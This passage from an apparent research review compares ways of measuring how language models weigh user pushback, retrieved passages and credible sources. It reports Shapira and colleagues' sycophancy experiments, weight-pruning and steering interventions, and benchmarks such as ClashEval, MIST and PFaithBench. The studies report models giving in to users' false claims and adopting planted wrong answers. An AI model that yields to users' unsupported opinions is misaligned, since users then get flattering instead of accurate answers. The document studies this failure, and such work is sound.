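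In another experiment, the prompt stated that the source was right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. Models followed the source more often as the stated figure rose, as they should. But every option the source endorsed was wrong, even when the stated figure was 90 percent. A score based on how often models adopt wrong answers would therefore penalize a model for giving more weight to a source described as more reliable.

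The researchers also tested whether models were trying to please the user. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false suggestion had about the same effect in both cases. The models could distinguish the two cases, because they used the difference in a points game where the best choice depended on who would see the reply. Trying to please the user therefore explains little of the suggestion's effect in this setting.

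In the comparison most relevant to scoring, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the model had first answered wrongly, which made up half of the items. In these questions, the user or source suggested the correct option. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggestion.

| Model | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a more credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
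| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A sycophancy test would rank Opus 5 far ahead. But Opus 5 also rejected nearly three quarters of the suggestions from credible sources, even though half of its first answers in this comparison were wrong. Sonnet 5 almost always followed such sources. Since right and wrong suggestions were equally common, a model that adopts 98 percent of them must get between 48 and 52 percent of its answers right.

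Whether that makes Sonnet 5 gullible depends on the standard. The prompts described these sources as trustworthy and gave no hint that they would be wrong half the time, so following them may well have been reasonable. Adopting 78 percent of a user's unsupported opinions is much harder to justify. For Opus 5, the 27 percent is the questionable figure, unless the model had unusually strong grounds for its own answers.

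The gap between the two models could simply mean that Opus 5 holds its answers more firmly. To rule this out, the researchers compared each model before and after attempts to reduce sycophancy. One system prompt told the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing, and another told it not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. Neither mentioned outside sources. For the smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state. The more these measures reduced how often a model adopted the user's suggestions, the more they reduced how often it adopted the credible source's, with a correlation of 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones. In a test containing only false claims from users, the whole effect would have looked like progress.

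### A shared cause inside the model

The same researchers then looked for weights that support both behaviors. For Llama and Qwen, they collected 512 replies in which the model had given in to a user, and estimated how setting each weight to zero would change the loss, a number that rises as a reply becomes less likely:

predicted change in loss = −weight × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

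They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers. They then set 1,000 of the others to zero, about one weight in ten million, picking those whose removal should most reduce giving in. They chose the weights without using any examples that included an outside source.

On new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4 to 37.5 percent and Qwen's from 51.3 to 29.4 percent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

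Both models also became less responsive to credible sources, even when those sources were right. The next table shows how much a suggestion raised the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of the suggested answer.

| Suggestion | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Correct answer from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

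In Llama, the intervention reduced the influence of the user's wrong answers by 35 percent and that of the reliable source's correct answers by 53 percent, so it reduced useful updating more than sycophancy. In Qwen, the reductions were 42 and 25 percent, which is a better result but still a substantial loss of useful updating.

A new selection using only claims from reliable sources shared 39 percent of its weights with the original selection in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen. Selections based on different samples of sycophantic replies shared 85 and 70 percent, respectively, while a selection based on plain factual recall shared about 1 percent. The overlap for reliable sources is far too large to be chance, but most of the selected weights differ, so a method that reduces sycophancy and preserves useful updating may be possible.

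Some interventions are already more selective. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B away from agreement and tested both sides of 25 topics. On topics where the model had agreed with whatever the user said, such as whether cats or dogs are better, agreement fell by 89 percent. Agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20 percent. A test using only the false side of the factual topics would have missed this loss, because the model hardly ever agreed that the Earth was flat even before steering.

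The link may also depend on how much a model can write before it answers. In their behavioral prompts, Shapira and colleagues asked for only the option letter. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) let small models reply freely to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the maximum reply length.

| Qwen3-4B on 1,000 MMLU questions | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
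| Right answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy after the challenge | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

A score that counts only abandoned right answers would show the model getting worse with more room, when in fact the challenge had started to help it. Whether a challenge helps overall depends on three quantities, which are the starting accuracy *a*, the share of wrong answers corrected *c*, and the share of right answers abandoned *k*:

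change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The change is positive when *a* is below c / (c + k). With the longer replies, this threshold was 76 percent, and Qwen3-4B started below it, at 66 percent.

Lee also trained a classifier on the model's internal states to predict which wrong answers it would correct. The classifier also helped to predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, but not when they were long. This suggests that the two behaviors are no longer linked when a model has room to reason. However, Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the challenge did not propose a different answer, so it is still unclear whether longer replies would help Opus 5 accept more good corrections or Sonnet 5 resist more bad ones.

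## Testing with right and wrong passages together

Several benchmarks since 2024 mix right and wrong passages to keep a model from scoring well by always copying the passages or always ignoring them. The benchmarks differ in which questions they include and how they combine the results, and on some of them one of these strategies still scores well.

### ClashEval

Wu and colleagues built ClashEval from 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. (Their counts for the six subjects add up to 1,278.) GPT-4o wrote each question from a web page that contained the answer. The tested model answered without the page, then with it, and then with copies in which the answer was wrong by a chosen amount. For most numbers, the researchers multiplied the right answer by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They shifted years by up to a century and altered names and places to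 three degrees. For example, "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitated adults. The original page gives 30 milligrams, but GPT-4o answered 20 from memory. It kept that answer when the page gave 3, 12 or 300, but switched to the page's figure when it was 30 or 45. It therefore accepted both a correction and an overdose. Those two pages differed only in the number, so a model that didn't remember the right dose had little basis for choosing between them.

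ClashEval has three measures:

- prior bias = P(final answer wrong | document right, closed-book answer wrong)
- context bias = P(final answer wrong | document wrong, closed-book answer right)
- accuracy = P(final answer right | document right or closed-book answer right)

Read literally, the third definition includes questions on which both sources are right. The published 2024 results cover only conflicts in which exactly one source is right, and they equal the plain average of the results for the two kinds of conflict.

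| Model | Keeps its right answer against a false document | Accepts a true document's correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 90.1% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 88.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 86.0% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 90.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 84.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 79.3% | 50.0% |

All six models were much better at accepting corrections than at resisting errors. Llama-3 scored the same as a blind policy, partly because it gave neither source's answer in 26 percent of the conflicts with false documents and 17 percent of those with true ones.

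The paper's published bias figures are half the size of the rates they appear to describe. GPT-4o repeated the false document's answer in 60.8 percent of the cases where its own answer was right, yet its published context bias is 30.4 percent. The published figures seem to be divided by the total number of conflicts of both kinds.

Models followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own. This is partly reasonable, because a tenfold overdose is less plausible than a slight one. But it makes the overall score depend on the mix of distortions. If the researchers had used more tenfold errors and fewer small ones, every model would probably have seemed better at rejecting false documents. At the same degree of distortion, Claude Opus followed false documents about 30 percent less often than GPT-4o.

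Models also followed the document less often when they had given their own answer a higher probability. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this to choose between a model's answers with and without the document. Their rule ranks the average token probability of each answer against other answers given under the same condition, with or without the document, and picks the answer with the higher rank.

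The rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. Doubling the published biases shows that the rule cut how often GPT-4o repeated false documents from 61 to about 21 percent of the relevant cases, but raised how often it kept its own wrong answer from 4 to 17 percent.

Testing with both right and wrong documents also changes the conclusions about longer prompts. When the researchers added four similar documents to each question, GPT-4o kept its right answers more often (53.5 percent, up from 35.5) and accepted corrections slightly less often (86.8 percent, down from 90.3), so the average of the two rates rose by about 7 points. Claude Opus kept its right answers about as often as before but accepted corrections less often (77.8 percent, down from 90.1), so its average fell by almost 6 points.

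### Situated faithfulness and human errors

Huang and colleagues, in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, ask every question twice, once with a true passage and once with a false one. They define situated faithfulness as the average of the two accuracies:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true passages + accuracy with false passages) / 2

Unlike ClashEval's accuracy, this average includes questions where the model's memory and the passage agree. A model that ignores every passage therefore scores its closed-book accuracy, which can be far above 50 percent, while one that copies every passage perfectly still scores 50 percent.

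The researchers also give (1 + *p*) / 2 as the upper bound on a model's score, where *p* is its closed-book accuracy. A perfect model could answer every question correctly with true passages, but with false passages it can rely only on its own knowledge, so its accuracy is at most *p*.

The test uses six datasets. In one, RedditQA, the false passages are Reddit posts that contain their writers' own mistakes. The researchers used a classifier to find posts with factual claims. GPT-4o then picked out claims that might be wrong and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. Another model checked that the post led to a wrong answer. Human annotators verified the right answer in authoritative sources and corrected or discarded faulty items. This left 226 questions, of which the researchers used 176 for testing.

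GPT-4o answered 84.1 percent of the test questions correctly without a passage, 12.5 percent with the mistaken Reddit posts in the prompt, and 94.9 percent with true passages. Its situated faithfulness was 53.7 percent. Ignoring every passage would have scored 84.1 percent, and the upper bound was 92 percent. Some of this loss came from following instructions, because the prompt included an instruction to use the passage.

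A method therefore has to beat closed-book accuracy. Huang and colleagues warned models that a passage might be wrong and had them weigh it against their own knowledge. The best version raised GPT-4o's average over the six datasets by 24.2 points, from 53.9 to 78.1. But GPT-4o would have scored 70.8 with no passages, so the method gained about 7 points over answering without them. For GPT-4o mini, the corresponding gains were 17.8 and 10.5 points.

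A training experiment with Llama-3-8B shows that the effect of copying passages depends on how many answers the model already knows. The model judged whether its own answer was right, and used the passage's answer if it judged its own to be wrong. After the researchers trained it on other datasets to make this judgment, it rejected nearly all its own answers on ClashEval and RedditQA, including most of the right ones, and so came close to copying every passage. Its situated faithfulness rose from 35.0 to 50.0 percent on ClashEval, where it knew only 19 percent of the answers, and fell from 75.6 to 51.7 percent on RedditQA, where it knew 77 percent.

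The upper bound is also less firm than the formula suggests. GPT-4o mini answered 20.0 percent of the ClashEval questions correctly without a passage, and 25.3 percent with a false passage and a warning in the prompt that the passage might be wrong. A false passage can contain true details that help a model recall the answer. In a multiple-choice test, a model that rejects the passage's answer can also guess among the remaining options.

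### Equal weighting is a choice

Suppose model A answers correctly with 95 percent of true passages and 40 percent of false ones, while model B manages 80 and 70 percent. Situated faithfulness ranks B first, at 75 percent against 67.5. If a fraction *f* of the passages are false, however, their accuracies are:

- A: 0.95 − 0.55*f*
- B: 0.80 − 0.10*f*

A and B are equally accurate when *f* is one third. A is more accurate when fewer than a third of the passages are false, and B is more accurate when more than a third are.

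| False passages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.3% | 79.5% |
| 33.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 75.0% |

Huang and colleagues' results include a real case very close to this one. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change at different speeds, GPT-4o mini got 93.7 percent right with true passages and 26.3 percent with false ones when it weighed the sources without writing out its reasoning. When it wrote out its reasoning, it got 82.7 and 47.0 percent. Written reasoning has the higher average when true and false passages count equally (64.9 against 60.0), but the unwritten method scores higher if fewer than about 35 percent of the passages are false.

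Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In a medical product, adopting a false dose might do ten times as much harm as failing to accept a correct one. If each error with a false passage is counted ten times, A is the better choice only when fewer than 5 percent of the passages are false. A tester who doesn't know how often the product's sources are wrong, or how much harm each kind of error does, should publish the two accuracies and let readers apply their own weights.

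Wu and colleagues caution that ClashEval contains far more document errors than real searches would return, so its bias rates don't describe ordinary use. Reweighting the results to match a realistic share of errors brings the estimate closer, but the passages may still be easier or harder to judge than real ones.

### MIST and the questions a model can already solve

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published MIST, the benchmark for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. Of its 1,000 questions, 800 are adapted from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and annotators wrote the other 200. Each question appears in four versions: with no added context, with a hint towards a plausible wrong answer, with a matching hint towards the right answer, and with related text that doesn't bear on the answer. The hints include answer keys, retrieved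 documents, forum replies and the user's own opinion.

The main measure is the correct-to-wrong rate:

correct-to-wrong rate = questions right without context and wrong with the misleading hint / questions right without context

The denominator leaves out questions that the model couldn't answer anyway, so a weak model doesn't look gullible merely because it knows less.

| Model | No context | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text | Correct-to-wrong rate |
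|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 86.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.7% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 12.9% |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3% | 56.7% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 39.7% |

Seed 1.8, a ByteDance model, abandoned right answers about three times as often as Gemini, though the two did almost equally well in the other three conditions.

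For GPT-5.5, the rate was 25.5 percent with retrieved documents, 18.3 percent with answer keys, 2.6 percent with forum replies and zero with the user's opinion. An answer key deserves more trust than a forum reply, so some of these changes may have been reasonable. GPT-5.5 abandoned 26.4 percent of its right answers to yes/no questions but only 0.7 percent of its right numerical answers, perhaps because it could redo the calculation. On many MIST items, the hint competes with the model's own working rather than with a remembered fact.

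The correct hints are meant to catch models that ignore all context, but they can't do this on questions a model already answers correctly, because it will give the right answer whether or not it reads the passage. Gemini got only 31 of the 1,000 questions wrong without context. If it ignored every hint, its accuracy with correct hints would fall by 1.9 points, from 98.8 to 96.9 percent, but its accuracy with misleading hints would rise to 96.9 percent. Its average over the four conditions would rise from 94.2 to 96.9 percent. Each of the other three models in the table would also get a higher average if it ignored every hint.

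Subtracting closed-book accuracy from accuracy with true passages shows in advance how much room a benchmark leaves for passages to improve accuracy. FutureBench, Lai and Huang's dataset of news events, leaves much more room than MIST. On its 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 answered about 78 percent correctly from memory and 92 percent with a true passage. DeepSeek-V3 answered 41 percent correctly from memory and 77 percent with a true passage.

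Lai and Huang warned the models in the prompt that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told them to put their own knowledge first. All five models then adopted fewer false answers, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. If the prompt had made them ignore the passages, that accuracy would have dropped by about 14 points for GPT-5.1 and 36 for DeepSeek-V3, so the result is good evidence that the models still accepted corrections.

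### What training on misleading items did

Sun and colleagues based their warning about blanket distrust on an experiment that trained models with only misleading hints. They used direct preference optimization to make replies that resisted the hint more probable relative to replies that followed it. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, with SCOPE, a balanced alternative, in the last row.

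| Training | No context | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Correct-to-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| Misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

After training on misleading hints only, Llama did worse with a correct hint than with no hint. A model that ignored hints would have scored about 71 percent in both conditions. Llama seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer the hint proposed, even when it was correct. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy with correct hints fell from 98.1 to 95.4 percent.

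SCOPE selects questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but gets wrong with a misleading one. For each question, it trains the model to prefer a right reply over a wrong one in all four versions of the prompt. Each version supplies a quarter of the training examples. After this training, Llama resisted misleading hints almost equally well and kept its accuracy with correct ones. In Qwen, SCOPE cut the correct-to-wrong rate from 35.0 to 16.3 percent with no loss in the other conditions.

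SCOPE selects questions that the model can already solve, so its correct hints mostly match the answers the model would have given anyway. The training therefore gives the model little practice in accepting corrections to wrong answers.

### Two rates from research on human reliance

Studies of people who receive advice from AI systems avoid the problem of questions already known by counting only disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) does this with two rates that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

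- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

If a passage replaces the advice, these two rates are the first two columns of the ClashEval table in reverse order. A stubborn model scores low on the first rate, which measures openness to correction, and a gullible model scores low on the second.

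An older approach counts how often people follow correct advice and how often they ignore incorrect advice, regardless of what they thought beforehand. *Explain To Decide* (2023) objects that this can't distinguish people who recognized good advice from people who already agreed with it. Accuracy with true passages has the same flaw when it includes questions the model can answer without them. Another common measure, the switch fraction, is how often people adopt advice they initially disagreed with. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this measures reliance but not whether the reliance was appropriate.

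The two rates can reveal opposite faults that similar averages hide. The people in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment averaged about 51 percent across the two rates, because they resisted wrong advice well but accepted little correct advice. GPT-4o averaged 61.5 percent on ClashEval, because it accepted correct passages well but resisted few wrong ones. The people would have needed help to accept more advice and GPT-4o to accept less, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

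Research on people is also uneven in what it measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance.

### Passages that don't contain the answer

A passage can also fail by leaving out the answer. In October 2026, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* introduced PFaithBench, which pairs each question with one passage that contains the answer and a nearly identical one that lacks it. Models are prompted to use only the passage and to say "I don't know" if it isn't sufficient. The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs, and in some of them the passage with the answer is counterfactual.

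A model can answer when it should abstain (over-answering) or abstain when it should answer (over-abstention). Of 39 models from seven families, 35 leaned towards over-answering. Some of the unsupported answers were correct and came from the model's memory. These count as failures because the model was instructed not to answer from memory, although a search chatbot's user might have welcomed them.

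The strictest score counts a question only if the model answers correctly with the sufficient passage and abstains with the insufficient one. The two separate accuracies don't determine this score. If a model answers correctly with 70 percent of the sufficient passages and abstains with 70 percent of the insufficient ones, it could get both right on 40 to 70 percent of the questions.

Joint scoring can also reverse a ranking. Qwen3.6-27B answered correctly on 81.4 percent of the sufficient passages when it reasoned before replying, and on 78.5 percent when it didn't. But with reasoning it abstained on only 43.4 percent of the insufficient passages, compared with 72.2 percent without. It handled both passages in the pair correctly on 33.8 percent of questions with reasoning and 55.2 percent without.

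Pairing by question is useful with false passages too. Lai and Huang found 877 questions that o4-mini answered correctly with both the true and the false passage when the prompt let it use its own judgment. When they told it to check the passage and either answer from it or abstain, it repeated the planted answer from the false passage and abstained with the true one on 195 of these questions. Separate averages would show both kinds of failure but not that they affected the same questions.

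In another experiment, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* trained Llama-3.1-8B with sufficient passages from questions that need several facts and insufficient passages from questions that need only one. The model learned to use the type of question as the cue for whether to answer. It answered 63 percent of multi-fact questions with insufficient passages and refused 62 percent of single-fact questions with sufficient ones. Swapping the sources reversed the pattern. When both passages in each training pair came from the same question, the model got 61 percent of multi-fact pairs right, compared with 30 percent for the untrained model, and 75 percent of single-fact pairs, compared with 40 percent.

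A test of true and false passages can contain the same kind of shortcut. In three of Huang and colleagues' datasets, the true passages came mostly from websites, and GPT-4o rewrote them to make the false ones. The researchers removed giveaway words such as "fake" and "imaginary", but GPT-4o's style could still reveal which passages are false. Having GPT-4o rewrite the true passages too, without changing their answers, would remove this cue.

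### What accuracy on pairs can't explain

A model can do well with both true and false passages without judging whether they are reliable. One of Huang and colleagues' rules keeps the model's own answer if the model's confidence is above 50 percent and otherwise gives the passage's answer. With GPT-4o, this rule averaged 74.3 percent, not far below the 78.1 percent of the best method, which did assess the passage.

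A model can also reject a passage because its claim is implausible. It can reject "Blob Lawnface" because nobody has such a name, and a dose of 300 milligrams because it is far outside the usual range. Both are good reasons for doubt, but they depend only on the claim and would be the same whether the passage cited a medical reference work or no source.

A model can notice that a claim is implausible and still accept it. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), a second model flagged implausible or dangerous medical evidence for two small open models. The two models then mentioned the problem more often in their reasoning, but they still tended to accept the evidence. Someone who saw only their final answers might conclude that they had missed the problem.

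Some pairs of true and false passages give a model almost nothing to judge by. When Lai and Huang asked about events after the models' training cutoffs, the models could answer only 1 to 10 percent of the questions from memory. The true and false passages had similar lengths, the same news style and no named source. GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer for 92.0 percent of the false passages and the right answer for 86.9 percent of the true ones. Its accuracy with false passages was very poor, but even careful reading would not have shown which passages to doubt. Testing whether a model weighs evidence requires keeping the question and the claim the same while varying the support for the claim.

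## Comparing the size of a change with the strength of the evidence

A test that varies the support for a claim can show whether a model updates more for a better source, but not whether it updates by the right amount. In the ten-option example, the source's answer should have raised the model's probability for option B from 2 percent to 42 percent when the source was right 80 percent of the time, and to 78 percent when it was right 95 percent of the time. A model that went to 5 and 10 percent would update too little, and one that went to 90 and 99 percent would update too much, even though both would respond more to the more accurate source.

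To tell these models apart, a tester has to know how large the change should have been. Nobody knows this for most web pages, so researchers have built artificial worlds and set the probabilities themselves, used evidence that comes as a count, and compared models' updates with what turned out to be true. An easier approach compares a model's updates with its own estimates of how strong the evidence is, but this only tests whether the model is consistent with itself.

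### A world with a known prior

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on written records of 9 million games. In each game, the player has to leave a room, and obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit. A key and a hammer lie beside the chest. In a normal game, the key opens the chest 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed game, the key never works and the hammer does. The game answers every failed attempt with "nothing", so a failure with the key may be bad luck or a sign that the rule has changed.

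After *k* failures with the key, an ideal player believes that the rule has changed with probability

π(*k*) = *v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*) × 0.2^*k*)

Here *v* is the share of games in which the rule changes, and 0.2 is the chance that the key fails in a normal game. The key always fails in a changed game, so a failure is 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as likely there as in a normal game, and each one multiplies the odds of a change by 5. For a rule that changes in 5 percent of games, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 5 to 19, 25 to 19 and 125 to 19 after one, two and three failures. The corresponding probabilities are 21, 57 and 87 percent.

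In the training games, a program tried the key first and, after each failure, switched to the hammer with exactly the ideal probability. To see what the models had learned, the researchers calculated the hammer's share of the total probability a model gave to the two tools as its next move. That share was 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two, almost the same as the ideal belief. For rules that appeared often in training, the models were within two points of the ideal on average.

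When the researchers varied how often a rule appeared, these models changed less after each failure for rules that appeared in only 900 games than for common ones. A first look at OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model, showed the opposite pattern, with smaller changes for more strongly learned rules. A tester who uses a fact's popularity to predict resistance to evidence is therefore relying on a relationship that depends on the model's training.

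### When choices stop showing beliefs

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the same models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for leaving the room within a limited number of moves. The table shows the hammer's share of the probability before and after this training.

| Situation | Ideal belief that the rule has changed | Before | After | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes in 5% of games, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
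| Rule changes in 5% of games, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| Rule changes in 30% of games, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

With one attempt left, the hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). These are equal when π is 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44 percent. A player who wants to win should use the key when the belief π is below 44 percent and the hammer when it is above, even if the two probabilities are close. If the belief is 57 percent, switching to the hammer in every game wins more often than switching in 57 percent of games.

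Training moved the models towards this policy and away from the ideal beliefs. The hammer's share after two failures went from 1 point to 20 points away from the ideal belief, and from 44 points to 23 points away from the best choice. The researchers reported the two distances separately because training would make the model score worse on beliefs but better on decisions.

This affects any conflict test that infers a belief from behavior. If a tester asks a question 100 times and the model gives the passage's answer 77 times, the model's belief in that answer may not be 77 percent. In this experiment, the evidence supported 57 percent. Asking once is even less informative, because a switch to the passage's answer shows only that the belief has passed some threshold.

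The threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A nurse who is warned that a dose is lethal, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the warning is right, shouldn't give the dose. A tester who saw only that she withheld it might conclude that she believed the warning. To measure a model's confidence in a claim, the tester has to ask for a probability and check that the stated probabilities match results. Judging whether the model acts well requires the tester to state how harmful each mistake would be.

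Reinforcement learning can also produce stubbornness that has little to do with how a model weighs evidence. In another experiment, timely switching was made rare in the training games. When the correct switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. The models almost never tried the hammer at the right moment, so there was almost nothing for training to reward, and the hammer's small initial probability fell by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

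All these models are tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and the evidence is a failed action in a game with a vocabulary of 108 words. Nothing in the experiment resembles judging a web page. The experiment is most useful to people who build conflict tests, who can use it to check their methods. If a method for measuring belief can't recover the 57 percent in a model trained to hold it, there is little reason to trust that method on a model whose beliefs nobody knows.

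### Evidence that comes as a count

Suppose one source has been right in 8 of 10 past cases and another in 80 of 100, so both have a record of 80 percent. If each then makes five mistakes in a row, the first record falls to 8 of 15, or 53 percent, and the second to 80 of 105, or 76 percent. A reader deciding how far to trust a source therefore needs to know the number of cases as well as the percentage.

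Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They measured both with coin tosses. A model first received some tosses, then a further batch, and finally estimated the coin's rate of heads. The researchers varied the two batches and fitted the equation

estimate = *c* + *a* × π + *S* × κ

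Here π is the proportion of heads in the old tosses (not the belief π(*k*) in the key game) and κ is the proportion in the new ones. The slope *a* is how much the old tosses still affect the estimate, *S* is how much the new ones affect it, and *c* is a constant. If there are *m* new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

Suppose a reader who starts with no view about the coin is given 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. Under Bayes' rule, this reader's slopes are *a* = 64/82 = 0.78 and *S* = 16/82 = 0.195, so *w* is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64, the number of old tosses. Now suppose that changing the old tosses from 25 to 75 percent heads raises a model's estimate by 25 points, and the same change to the new tosses raises it by 20. The slopes are then 0.5 and 0.4, so *w* is 16 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 20, which means the model gives the 64 old tosses only the weight that 20 should have.

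Because *w* is a ratio, it isn't affected by a model's tendency to keep its estimates cautiously near 50 percent, which would shrink both slopes by the same factor. The distance an estimate moves is harder to interpret, since a small movement may come from a firm belief or from general caution about extreme numbers.

The researchers gave nine open-weight models the same 64 tosses, either as a list of outcomes or as a one-sentence summary of the counts. They asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss is heads. Neither difference should affect an ideal reader's estimate. Depending on the model, the 64 tosses were weighted as if there were 20 to 53 of them when listed and 9 to 151 when summarized.

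| Model | Expected heads in 100: list | Expected heads in 100: summary | Next toss: list | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weights were no more accurate in the larger models. They were off by a factor of about 2.1 on average in the models with up to 32 billion parameters, and by 2.5 in the three largest. Some were too high and others too low, so a tester can't correct for the errors with a constant.

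A model could give similar estimates for two prompts and then respond differently to the same new evidence. In six models, the researchers picked pairs of prompts, one with the list and one with the summary, that produced estimates within two points of each other. They then added the same 16 tosses to both prompts. In five of the six models, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. A test that compared only the first estimates would have missed this difference.

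Li and colleagues think that the models keep no running count of their evidence and make a new estimate from the text each time, so the layout of the text affects the result. Their results with reasoning support this. When three of the models could reason first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67 in either format. Models that miscounted based their answers on the wrong total. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed the list and the summary close to correctly, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

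One part of the study comes close to a knowledge conflict. The prompt stated a probability of heads, attributed it to a source whose earlier reports had been accurate 95 or 55 percent of the time, and then showed 16 tosses that might contradict it. A sensible reader would discount the less reliable source at the start and drop its claim once the tosses went against it. Of the six models in this part, only Qwen3-32B did both, but it discounted the less reliable source much too little. Its first estimate followed that source with a slope of 0.82 and the more reliable one with a slope of 0.99. If a source is uninformative whenever it isn't accurate, those slopes should be 0.55 and 0.95.

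The same method revealed a weakness in activation steering. The researchers steered two 8-billion-parameter models as the models continued a list of coin tosses, shifting the probability of heads on the next toss to roughly what a different list would have produced. The models' stated estimates of the coin's rate of heads moved by at most 5 points. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 percent of the shift in probability remained in one model and 24 percent in the other, whereas about 42 percent of the difference between real lists remained. A neutral passage of the same length left the shift in place. Developers who use steering to make a model more or less open to documents should therefore add new evidence before judging the result.

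Li and colleagues did not test retrieved documents. When a question has a fixed list of answers, such as who directed a film, the starting odds and the likelihood ratio are enough to determine the warranted answer, so no separate count is needed. Counts matter when the model has to learn a rate, such as a source's reliability. A chatbot that condenses ten search results into "eight of ten pages agree" may weigh that summary quite differently from the pages themselves.

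### Outcomes as the yardstick

Most real cases have neither a known prior nor a count, but the correct answer sometimes becomes known later. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark built on such cases. It contains about 96,000 biological hypotheses that published experiments have tested directly. A hypothesis might state that a certain drug lowers the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 related results, such as the effect of the same drug in other cell lines, and after each one it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. It never receives the result of the direct test.

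The researchers measure each change in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. An update of 10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten, and one of 3 decibans roughly doubles them. A move from 50 to 80 percent raises the odds from 1 to 4, which is 6 decibans.

They then test whether the size of an update matches the change in how often the hypothesis is true. For each model, they sort the updates into five groups by size and compare the odds that the hypothesis is true after each group with the odds after near-zero updates, using cases in which the model started from a similar belief. The main result is β, the slope of the line through these points. In the simplest case, half of the hypotheses are true after near-zero updates, and one group of updates averages 10 decibans.

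| Share true after the 10-deciban updates | Odds | Warranted change | Slope β | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 2.5 to 1 | 4 decibans | 0.4 | Overreaction |
| 91% | 10 to 1 | 10 decibans | 1 | The right size |
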